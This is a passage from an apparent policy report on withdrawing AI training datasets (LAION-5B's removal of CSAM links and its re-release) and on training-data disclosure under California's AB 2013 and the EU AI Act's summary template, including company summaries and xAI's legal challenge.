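On December 19, 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to known or likely images of child sexual abuse. In a notice that day, LAION (2023) said it was "temporarily taking down" its datasets for this reason, and noted that European data protection law requires such material to be deleted immediately. LAION later said it had also removed the derivatives it knew of and had urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. This withdrawal was much clearer than either of the two in 2019.

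LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg journalists only a day before the report came out. It argued that researchers should report dangerous material to a dataset's author before telling the press, as they would with a security flaw, so that the author can act before more people find out. Stanford may have disagreed, but LAION has a point about the risk of publicizing links that still work.

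LAION re-released the dataset as Re-LAION-5B on August 30, 2024. It had compared the dataset's checksums with lists from Stanford and two child protection organizations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and removed the 2,236 links that matched, without opening any of them. LAION calls this number an upper limit and says it refutes claims that the dataset held many thousands of such links. But the limit covers only images the organizations knew about by July 2024, because comparing checksums cannot detect an image that nobody has reported.

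LAION also removed links that its filters flagged as suspicious. One of the new versions has about 65 million fewer links than the original, and a stricter one has 176 million fewer. People with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete the links that were removed. The comparison does not reveal which links lead to illegal material, because the 2,236 links are mixed in with tens of millions of mostly harmless ones.

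In the bus team's dataset, however, every recording missing from version 1.1 belongs to someone who withdrew, so anyone who has both versions can pick out the 12 speakers. The team can't prevent this, but it can avoid publishing anything else about those speakers or their reasons for withdrawing.

Re-LAION-5B is also easier to manage than the original. People are now asked for their contact information before they download it from Hugging Face, so LAION can write to them if it finds another problem.

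Reissuing the dataset did not change the models already trained on the old version. The Stanford report recommended that publishers stop distributing those models where feasible. LAION could not have forced Runway, a company that helped develop the image generator Stable Diffusion, to withdraw version 1.5, but PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway later removed it from Hugging Face.

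### Whether notices reach anyone

None of these studies compared similar datasets withdrawn with and without a clear notice, so the effect of a notice is hard to judge. Luccioni and colleagues examined six full or partial withdrawals. Only the withdrawal notice for Tiny Images, a large collection of very small pictures with some offensive labels, asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies. The dataset still circulated widely afterward, though it might have been used even more without the request.

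Gracia's study better measures a related problem, which is whether official corrections reach training data. It searched EurlexResources, a collection of European Union laws, for passages that the EU had since corrected. Of the 2,082 corrections it could test, 1,989 (95.5%) were missing, and the dataset still contained the errors. For instance, one French text required people to keep records for at least one year, when the correct period was two years.

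Scientific retractions were recorded little better. Gracia estimates that peS2o contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and found that 79% of a sample did not mention the retraction. Researchers can also overlook retraction notices in a database. OpenAlex, a public index of research, correctly marked 392 of 397 retracted papers, yet 212 of the 397 were cited a year or more after retraction, though some of these citations may have criticized the papers.

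Gracia also showed five language models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the correction 53.4% of the time, little better than chance. When each passage had a date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, they chose correctly 92.9% of the time. This test was easy because the label nearly gave away the answer, and it does not show what labels in training data would do. But it suggests that people who build datasets should keep notices attached to the text itself.

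These figures should be treated with some caution because a single AI model did nearly all the reading and classifying, and the search of EU laws failed its first accuracy check. Gracia then changed the search rule, and a second check found no errors in 30 cases. But 95.5% is so far from an acceptable figure that moderate errors would not change the conclusion.

### How to withdraw a dataset

Luccioni and colleagues propose a standard report for withdrawals, covering the risks, the timetable, ways to appeal, and what happens to the data afterward. San Joaquin and colleagues adapt the idea to benchmarks and add partial withdrawal, in which the author removes or repairs only the faulty part. Together with the cases above, their proposals suggest the following procedure:

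1. State the reason, the versions affected, and whether people should delete their copies or merely stop using them for new work.
2. Give a date and a contact for questions and objections. If the data endangers someone, remove it first and hear objections later.
3. Keep the datasheet, license, changelog and checksums online at the same persistent address, with the notice at the top.
4. Write to known users, and post the notice wherever the dataset was announced.
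5. Name the derivatives, including models, and say whether the reason applies to each.
6. Explain how to read earlier results, and who may still have access for purposes such as research or a legal investigation.

Authors will often find the fifth step the hardest, because a fault may or may not carry over from a dataset to its derivatives. If they withdraw a dataset for its offensive labels, a derivative with the same pictures and new labels may be acceptable. But if the people in the pictures never consented, every derivative that contains the pictures has the same fault.

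The bus team's notice could be short: "We have withdrawn version 1.0 because 12 speakers no longer consent to its use. Please delete the 240 recordings on the attached list and use version 1.1. We know of one model trained on version 1.0, for a telephone helpline, and have asked its owner to consider retraining it." If the team left out the reason to avoid awkward questions, the charity could assume that the new version only fixed typing errors and keep using the old one.

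Withdrawing a benchmark usually creates less work for its users than withdrawing training data. San Joaquin and colleagues note that developers can run existing models on the replacement test. The charity, by contrast, would have to retrain its model to remove the influence of the 240 recordings.

### When the author has gone

Students graduate, grants end and companies close, so there may be nobody left to write a notice. Peng and colleagues argue for separating responsibility from blame, because people who did nothing to cause a harm may still be well placed to reduce it. Dataset creators also told them that extra duties could make undervalued work even less attractive, which is another reason to share those duties.

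Hosting sites are in the best position to act, since practitioners see their pages before downloading anything. Longjohn and colleagues want these sites to keep a permanent page for each withdrawn dataset, with the report and the original description. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues propose that sites such as Kaggle have an administrator, who would check the license, identifier and documentation of new medical datasets, and a steward, who would monitor their upkeep afterward. They hope institutions will pay for both roles, because the sites already rely heavily on unpaid contributors.

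Hosts can also disappear. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) describes "dead" and "zombie" repositories and warns that some archives meant to preserve research are adding to the loss of material. Dataset authors should therefore keep a copy of the documentation with a second institution.

Conferences can reach researchers who never revisit a dataset's page. Peng and colleagues suggest that conferences require authors to name every dataset they used, justify the choice, and check whether it has been withdrawn. Reviewers could verify a dataset's status quickly if they had the central list of withdrawn datasets that Luccioni and colleagues propose. But conferences can't impose these requirements on companies that don't publish.

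San Joaquin and colleagues propose letting government agencies or industry groups publish lists of benchmarks that people should no longer rely on, with a right of appeal for the benchmarks' authors. They sketch how the European Union's AI Office could do this for tests of dangerous abilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons. Outsiders may be more willing to act than AI companies, which have little reason to retire a test on which their models do well. However, although an agency can judge from published results that a test has become too easy, it would not know that 12 speakers had changed their minds.

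The practitioner may then be the only one who can act. Before each new round of training, the charity should check the dataset's page and paper for notices. It should keep all its copies in one place and record which models it trained on them. If the bus team has disbanded and a speaker writes to the charity directly, the charity can delete that person's 20 recordings, leave them out of the next round of training, and ask the hosting site to post a notice for other users.

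## Disclosing training data when one company is both author and practitioner

Before using the bus company's recordings, the charity could read their page, test a sample and write to the team. It can't do any of this with the training data if it builds on a model from a large AI company. Such a company usually collects the data, filters it and trains on it without releasing any of it, so it is both dataset author and practitioner. Its engineers can open the files and ask a colleague why something is missing, but people outside the company can't see the decisions made about the data.

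Companies used to disclose more about their training data. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that OpenAI published the exact composition of the training data for GPT-3, the model behind ChatGPT's initial success, but nothing comparable for GPT-4. California and the European Union have since required some disclosure.

### Who is asking

Rights holders want to know whether a company used their work, so that they can object, ask for payment or sue. Data subjects want to know whether it used their words or pictures. Businesses that build on a model need to know which languages and groups of people the data covers, and researchers want to judge the model's limits. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) recognizes all these interests and adds an interest in competition, since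 a company may want to know whether rivals trained on output from its model.

These readers make different decisions, and one document is unlikely to suit them all. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) advise companies to start by asking who will read a disclosure and what it should help them decide. They have spent decades on corporate reporting about climate and human rights, where companies faced the same problem.

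Asking a company directly has not worked well. Researchers at two Californian universities sent formal requests for personal data to OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. According to the Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*, none of the replies addressed the question about training data.

### Why companies say little

Companies that don't disclose their training data most often cite trade secrets. xAI, which makes the Grok models, told a court that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). This argument is more convincing for the choice of data than for the data itself. Anyone can crawl the web, but a competitor who knew which parts of it had improved Grok could skip months of experiments.

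Lawsuits are another reason companies don't disclose their training data, though they mention it less often. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes copyright litigation as an incentive for developers to stay opaque. After the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawyer would hesitate to let a client name its sources.

Privacy and security also justify withholding some details about training data. Publishing the records would expose the people in them, and a list of exact web addresses could show attackers where to plant false material, as researchers warned LAION. But neither concern is a good reason to hide the name of a large, well-known collection such as Common Crawl, because disclosing that a company trained on it endangers nobody.

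### California's twelve categories

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, covers generative AI systems that are available to Californians and date from 2022 or later. The developer must post documentation of the training data on its own website, including a "high-level summary" that covers twelve points. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the law. The table lists the law's twelve points beside the answers in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a five-paragraph page that covers all the company's systems together.

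| What the law asks for | What OpenAI answers |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent | Some "may be protected by copyright" |
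| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Some comes through partnerships |
| Whether it includes personal information | Some may |
| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | Some may |
| Cleaning and processing, and their purpose | "A variety of techniques", for performance and accuracy |
| When the developer collected it | Since about 2018, and continuing |
| When the developer first used it | 2021 |
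| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI touches on all twelve points in the law but names no dataset or owner. The law requires it to say whether the data includes personal information. OpenAI says that it may, which is true of any large collection of web pages.

A small company's disclosure can be just as brief. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) follows the law's numbering, so each answer is easy to match to a point in the law, but its entry for sources and owners lists only "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets".

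The law applies to far more than the companies that train the largest models. A developer is any person, partnership, company, or state or local agency that designs, codes, produces or "substantially modifies" an AI system for public use. A substantial modification is a new version or update that materially changes what the system does or how well it does it, expressly including the results of retraining and fine-tuning. "Training" also covers testing and validation, so data used only to test a model belongs in the summary.

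If the charity fine-tunes an existing language model on its call transcripts and offers Californians the resulting chatbot, it is probably a developer, even though it did not build the original model. It would have to describe the data "used by the developer", which seems to mean its own transcripts and tests, and disclose that the transcripts contain personal information. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) advises companies that materially modify other companies' models to check whether the law covers them.

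The only exemptions are for systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity or flying aircraft, and for defense systems available only to a federal entity. Small companies and publishers of free models have no general exemption (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

The law does not define "high-level". An earlier version of the bill required a description of each dataset, but legislators replaced this with the looser wording, according to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup. The firm doubts that one collective summary fits the law's purpose. If a developer can list several sources together, readers will not know which dataset came from which source. The law also sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI expects the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law and reports that the state's Justice Department has requested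 money to do so.

### The European template

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. It also covers free and open-source models.

Unlike California, the EU prescribes a form. The Commission's template opens with the provider, the model and the amount of each kind of data, and ends with how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. In between it divides the data by source:

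| Source | What the company has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licenses, and for which kinds of data |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages it crawled | Its crawlers and their behavior, the dates, the types of site, and the top 10% of domain names |
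| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products |
| Synthetic data | The models that produced it, by name if they are on the market |
| Anything else | A description in words |

The thresholds determine who can find out whether their data was used. A public dataset counts as large, and has to be named, only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that went into the model. A company that trained on 100,000 hours of public audio would have to name only datasets of more than 3,000 hours. The bus team's 13,380 ten-second recordings come to about 37 hours. The team, or a speaker who had withdrawn consent, could search every summary in Europe without learning who had used the recordings.

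For crawled pages, the company ranks domain names, such as example.com, by how much content it took from each, and has to list the top 10%. If it used pages from 2 million domains, it has to list 200,000. A small company has to list 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower, so for the same crawl it would list 1,000. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that it is unclear whether to rank text, images and video separately or together. This matters to newspapers because one video site can supply more bytes than thousands of them.

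The size figures are very coarse. For text, the company ticks one of three boxes, and the middle one covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in that band could have 10,000 times as much training text as another. Open Future had proposed precise quantities, and complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission watered them down.

The Commission explains this as a balance between disclosure and trade secrets. It requires little detail about licensed data, for instance, because the rights holders signed the contracts and already know what they licensed. That is reasonable for the rights holders, but a business customer was not party to those contracts and learns only that some licenses exist.

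A business that modifies a model enough to become the provider of a new one has to summarize only the data it added. It must also name the original model and link to that model's summary if one is available. This is sensible, since the business can't describe data it never saw. But if the original model's summary is vague, the summaries of everyone who builds on that model will have the same gap.

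Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to order corrections and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It checks whether the company has filled in the form properly, but will not investigate whether a particular work was in the data. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies answer rights holders who ask about this.

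### What a newspaper and a charity can learn

The published summaries can be tested against ordinary questions from two readers. A newspaper wants to know whether a company trained a model on the newspaper's website. The charity wants to know whether a model will work for callers over 65 from region B, and whether it was already trained on the bus company's recordings, which would make them unsuitable for testing it.

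OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and uses the European Commission's template. OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl. Common Crawl's index is public, so a newspaper can check whether its pages are in the dataset. If they are, OpenAI may have trained on them or may have filtered them out.

The list of crawled domains would be more informative, but OpenAI gives only kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", where the template calls for the names of the top 10% of domains. OpenAI may be relying on the Commission's notice, which also describes the list as a "summarised narrative form", but that phrase doesn't seem to justify leaving out every domain name.

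When asked whether it has licensing agreements with rights holders, OpenAI added a box marked "Other" instead of ticking yes or no. It explained that it enters into broad partnerships, which may include access to non-public archives, and that it does not pursue partnerships solely to get publicly available data. The last point is especially useful to a newspaper preparing to negotiate, because it suggests that OpenAI might pay for the archive but not for articles anyone can read.

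The charity gets less information. OpenAI reports more than a million hours of audio, "strong English coverage" and substantial coverage of the EU's official languages, but doesn't mention dialects or ages. It lists smaller public datasets, including speech, only as a general category. Both of the charity's requirements are therefore untestable, in the terms it used for the bus company's data, so it will have to try the model on new recordings of its own callers.

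Some of OpenAI's answers are hard to reconcile. It says its crawling began around March 2013, but in its California disclosure it dates its data collection from about 2018, and the company was founded in 2015. Perhaps 2013 is the date of the oldest pages. It also answers "no" when asked whether it trained on users' interactions with the model, then "yes" for its other products, including ChatGPT. The "no" may be literally correct, since nobody outside OpenAI could have talked to GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it would mislead a ChatGPT user who stopped reading there.

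Anthropic (2026) used the same template for Claude Opus 5. It gives a crawling period of March 2024 to July 2026 and describes the sources as "most forms of publicly available online data", which would include almost any newspaper's website. Anthropic, too, describes types of content where the template calls for domain names. The charity does get one definite fact from a simple field: the crawled data consisted of text and images, so any recorded speech in the training data must have come from somewhere else.

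Books show how much these documents leave out. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* lists "physical texts" among material it may obtain from third parties. The court papers in *Bartz* list the company's sources and the approximate number of books from each, so a novelist would have learned far more from that lawsuit than from any disclosure the company has published.

### How companies compare

Large companies were slow to publish anything in the EU's format. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Both companies described the training data only very briefly, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report an exhaustive search that found five summaries by January 12, 2026, none from a major provider.

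The prospect of fines changed this quickly. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, three days before enforcement began. By August 7, AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group behind the January search, had found 39 summaries, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By December it had found 80, according to its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. The group lists another 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it could not find one, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.5 and Veo 3.1. It may have missed some, because companies publish summaries in different places and nobody keeps a central register.

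Blankvoort and colleagues grade each summary with 242 checks. Some cover transparency, such as whether the information is clear, complete and consistent. Others cover usefulness, meaning whether readers can find, understand and act on the document.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | B+ | B+ |
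| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

All six of the OpenAI summaries graded so far received the same pair of grades. The seven summaries that earned an A+ for usefulness came from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI, none of which competes at the top of the market. So the form can be filled in well, although an organization that wants others to copy its work gives up little by doing so. The graders also judge only from the documents, so a company that confidently described data it had never used could get a good mark.

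Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 13 companies in December 2025, reached a similar conclusion by asking companies to report on their own practices. Orr cites its finding that the makeup of training data remains among the most opaque aspects of AI systems, especially how companies acquire the data and what it is like. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, Anthropic describes how its crawler behaves and mentions paid contractors and users who opted in. It explains its rules for collecting data but reveals little about what it collected.

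Even thin summaries can be useful when compared. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, reports that xAI chose the largest size band for text, images, audio and video, and said it had used all six categories of source. These answers reveal little about Grok on their own, but Maynard has put several companies' answers into one public dataset. Maynard finds that the questions about sources distinguish between the companies, while the size bands group very different models together.

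In late August 2026, the Commission used its new powers for the first time and asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The letters went to developers who had not published the form or had not answered earlier informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request will get another, and after that it risks a fine. Companies that published the form but left out the domain names will be harder cases.

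### xAI's case against California

xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It makes three constitutional claims. By compelling the company to speak about how it builds Grok, the state violates the First Amendment. By forcing it to reveal trade secrets without payment, the state takes its property, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. And the law is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose. In its reply on appeal, Popular AI reports, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect.

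California answers that the summaries are factual statements about a product, like many others that sellers have to make, and that they help people compare systems and see where a bias might come from. It adds that the law asks only for high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, a lawyer objects to letting the companies that build these systems decide what the public may know about them. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) finds it odd that xAI claims personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from other people as its own secret.

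On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. His decision depended largely on how strictly to review the law. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling purpose and a rule tightly fitted to it. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which gets less protection, and applied a more lenient test. He held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The lawyer Loring (2026) stresses that he did not declare the law constitutional.

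xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the arguments on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyers where its power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by November 28. It is considering only whether to suspend the law for xAI in the meantime, so even a ruling for xAI would leave the main questions open. Developers have to go on publishing summaries.

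The vagueness claim has some basis, since law firms that advise developers disagree on whether a bare list of sources is enough. The trade secret claim looks weaker after a year of disclosures. xAI's own Californian summary names only broad groups of data, and the company has now told the EU at least as much about Grok 4.5. If California accepts summaries like these, xAI loses very little by publishing one. The trade secret claim would be stronger if the state required developers to name their datasets, but the law would only start to help rights holders then.

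### Contents without reasons

Orr, who interviewed dataset authors with Crawford in 2022, doubts that more detail would be enough. A list of a dataset's contents doesn't explain why somebody included them, and those reasons determine whose data a company takes and who is harmed. Orr's example is the web crawler. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run one, and outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or which they visit first. Earlier research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favor older, well-connected, English-language sites run by institutions. A newspaper in a language with few speakers might find itself on a list of 200,000 domains and never learn that the crawler took ten pages from it and ten million from a foreign competitor.

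Orr also argues that documentation written afterwards turns improvised decisions into a tidy story, so readers can't see that anyone could have decided differently. Voluntary datasheets have the same weakness if the author fills them in at the end. The EU template deliberately omits the reasons for curation decisions. The Commission says in its notice that the template protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data", and in the field on illegal content, companies need not mention how they select data to make a model more capable. The reasons Orr wants are therefore closely related to the main information the Commission agreed to treat as confidential.

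People can still use a summary without knowing the reasons behind it, such as why an engineer preferred one filter to another. It can support a complaint. For example, OpenAI has stated in an official document that its crawler is designed to respect instructions in robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers should not access on a website. If a newspaper's server records show that the crawler ignored those instructions, the newspaper can send the records and the document to the AI Office. A summary can also help in a negotiation, as OpenAI's remark about partnerships does. A regulator can compare companies' summaries and ask the least forthcoming why they can't disclose as much as others did.

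The reply works only as far as the summaries contain definite statements. A newspaper can check a claim about robots.txt against its own records, but it can't check a phrase as vague as "region-specific portals". In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Stanford researchers Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of the laws themselves. They compare the laws to nutrition labels for food and find that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

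Rights holders have asked for a more direct remedy, the right to be told whether their own works are in the training data. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, would let a copyright owner sue a developer who failed to provide a list of the owner's works in the training data, for $1,000 per violation or actual damages if higher. Wu's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025) reports that OpenAI's copyright counsel told legislators in December 2025 not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the data. With such a right, the newspaper could get an answer to its question without rivals seeing the whole list, but the charity would not benefit because it holds no copyright in anything the company used.

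A company could give a regulator its reasons without publishing them. In the phases of accountability that Hutchinson and colleagues describe, a public summary supplies the first information, and a forum can then ask for more. The AI Office is such a forum and can demand documents and impose fines, whereas California's law gives nobody a similar right to question a developer. If the Office asked why a crawler had skipped small languages, a company that had kept dated development records could show who decided this and why. Without those records, it would have to reconstruct its reasons, and the Office could not tell whether they were the real ones.
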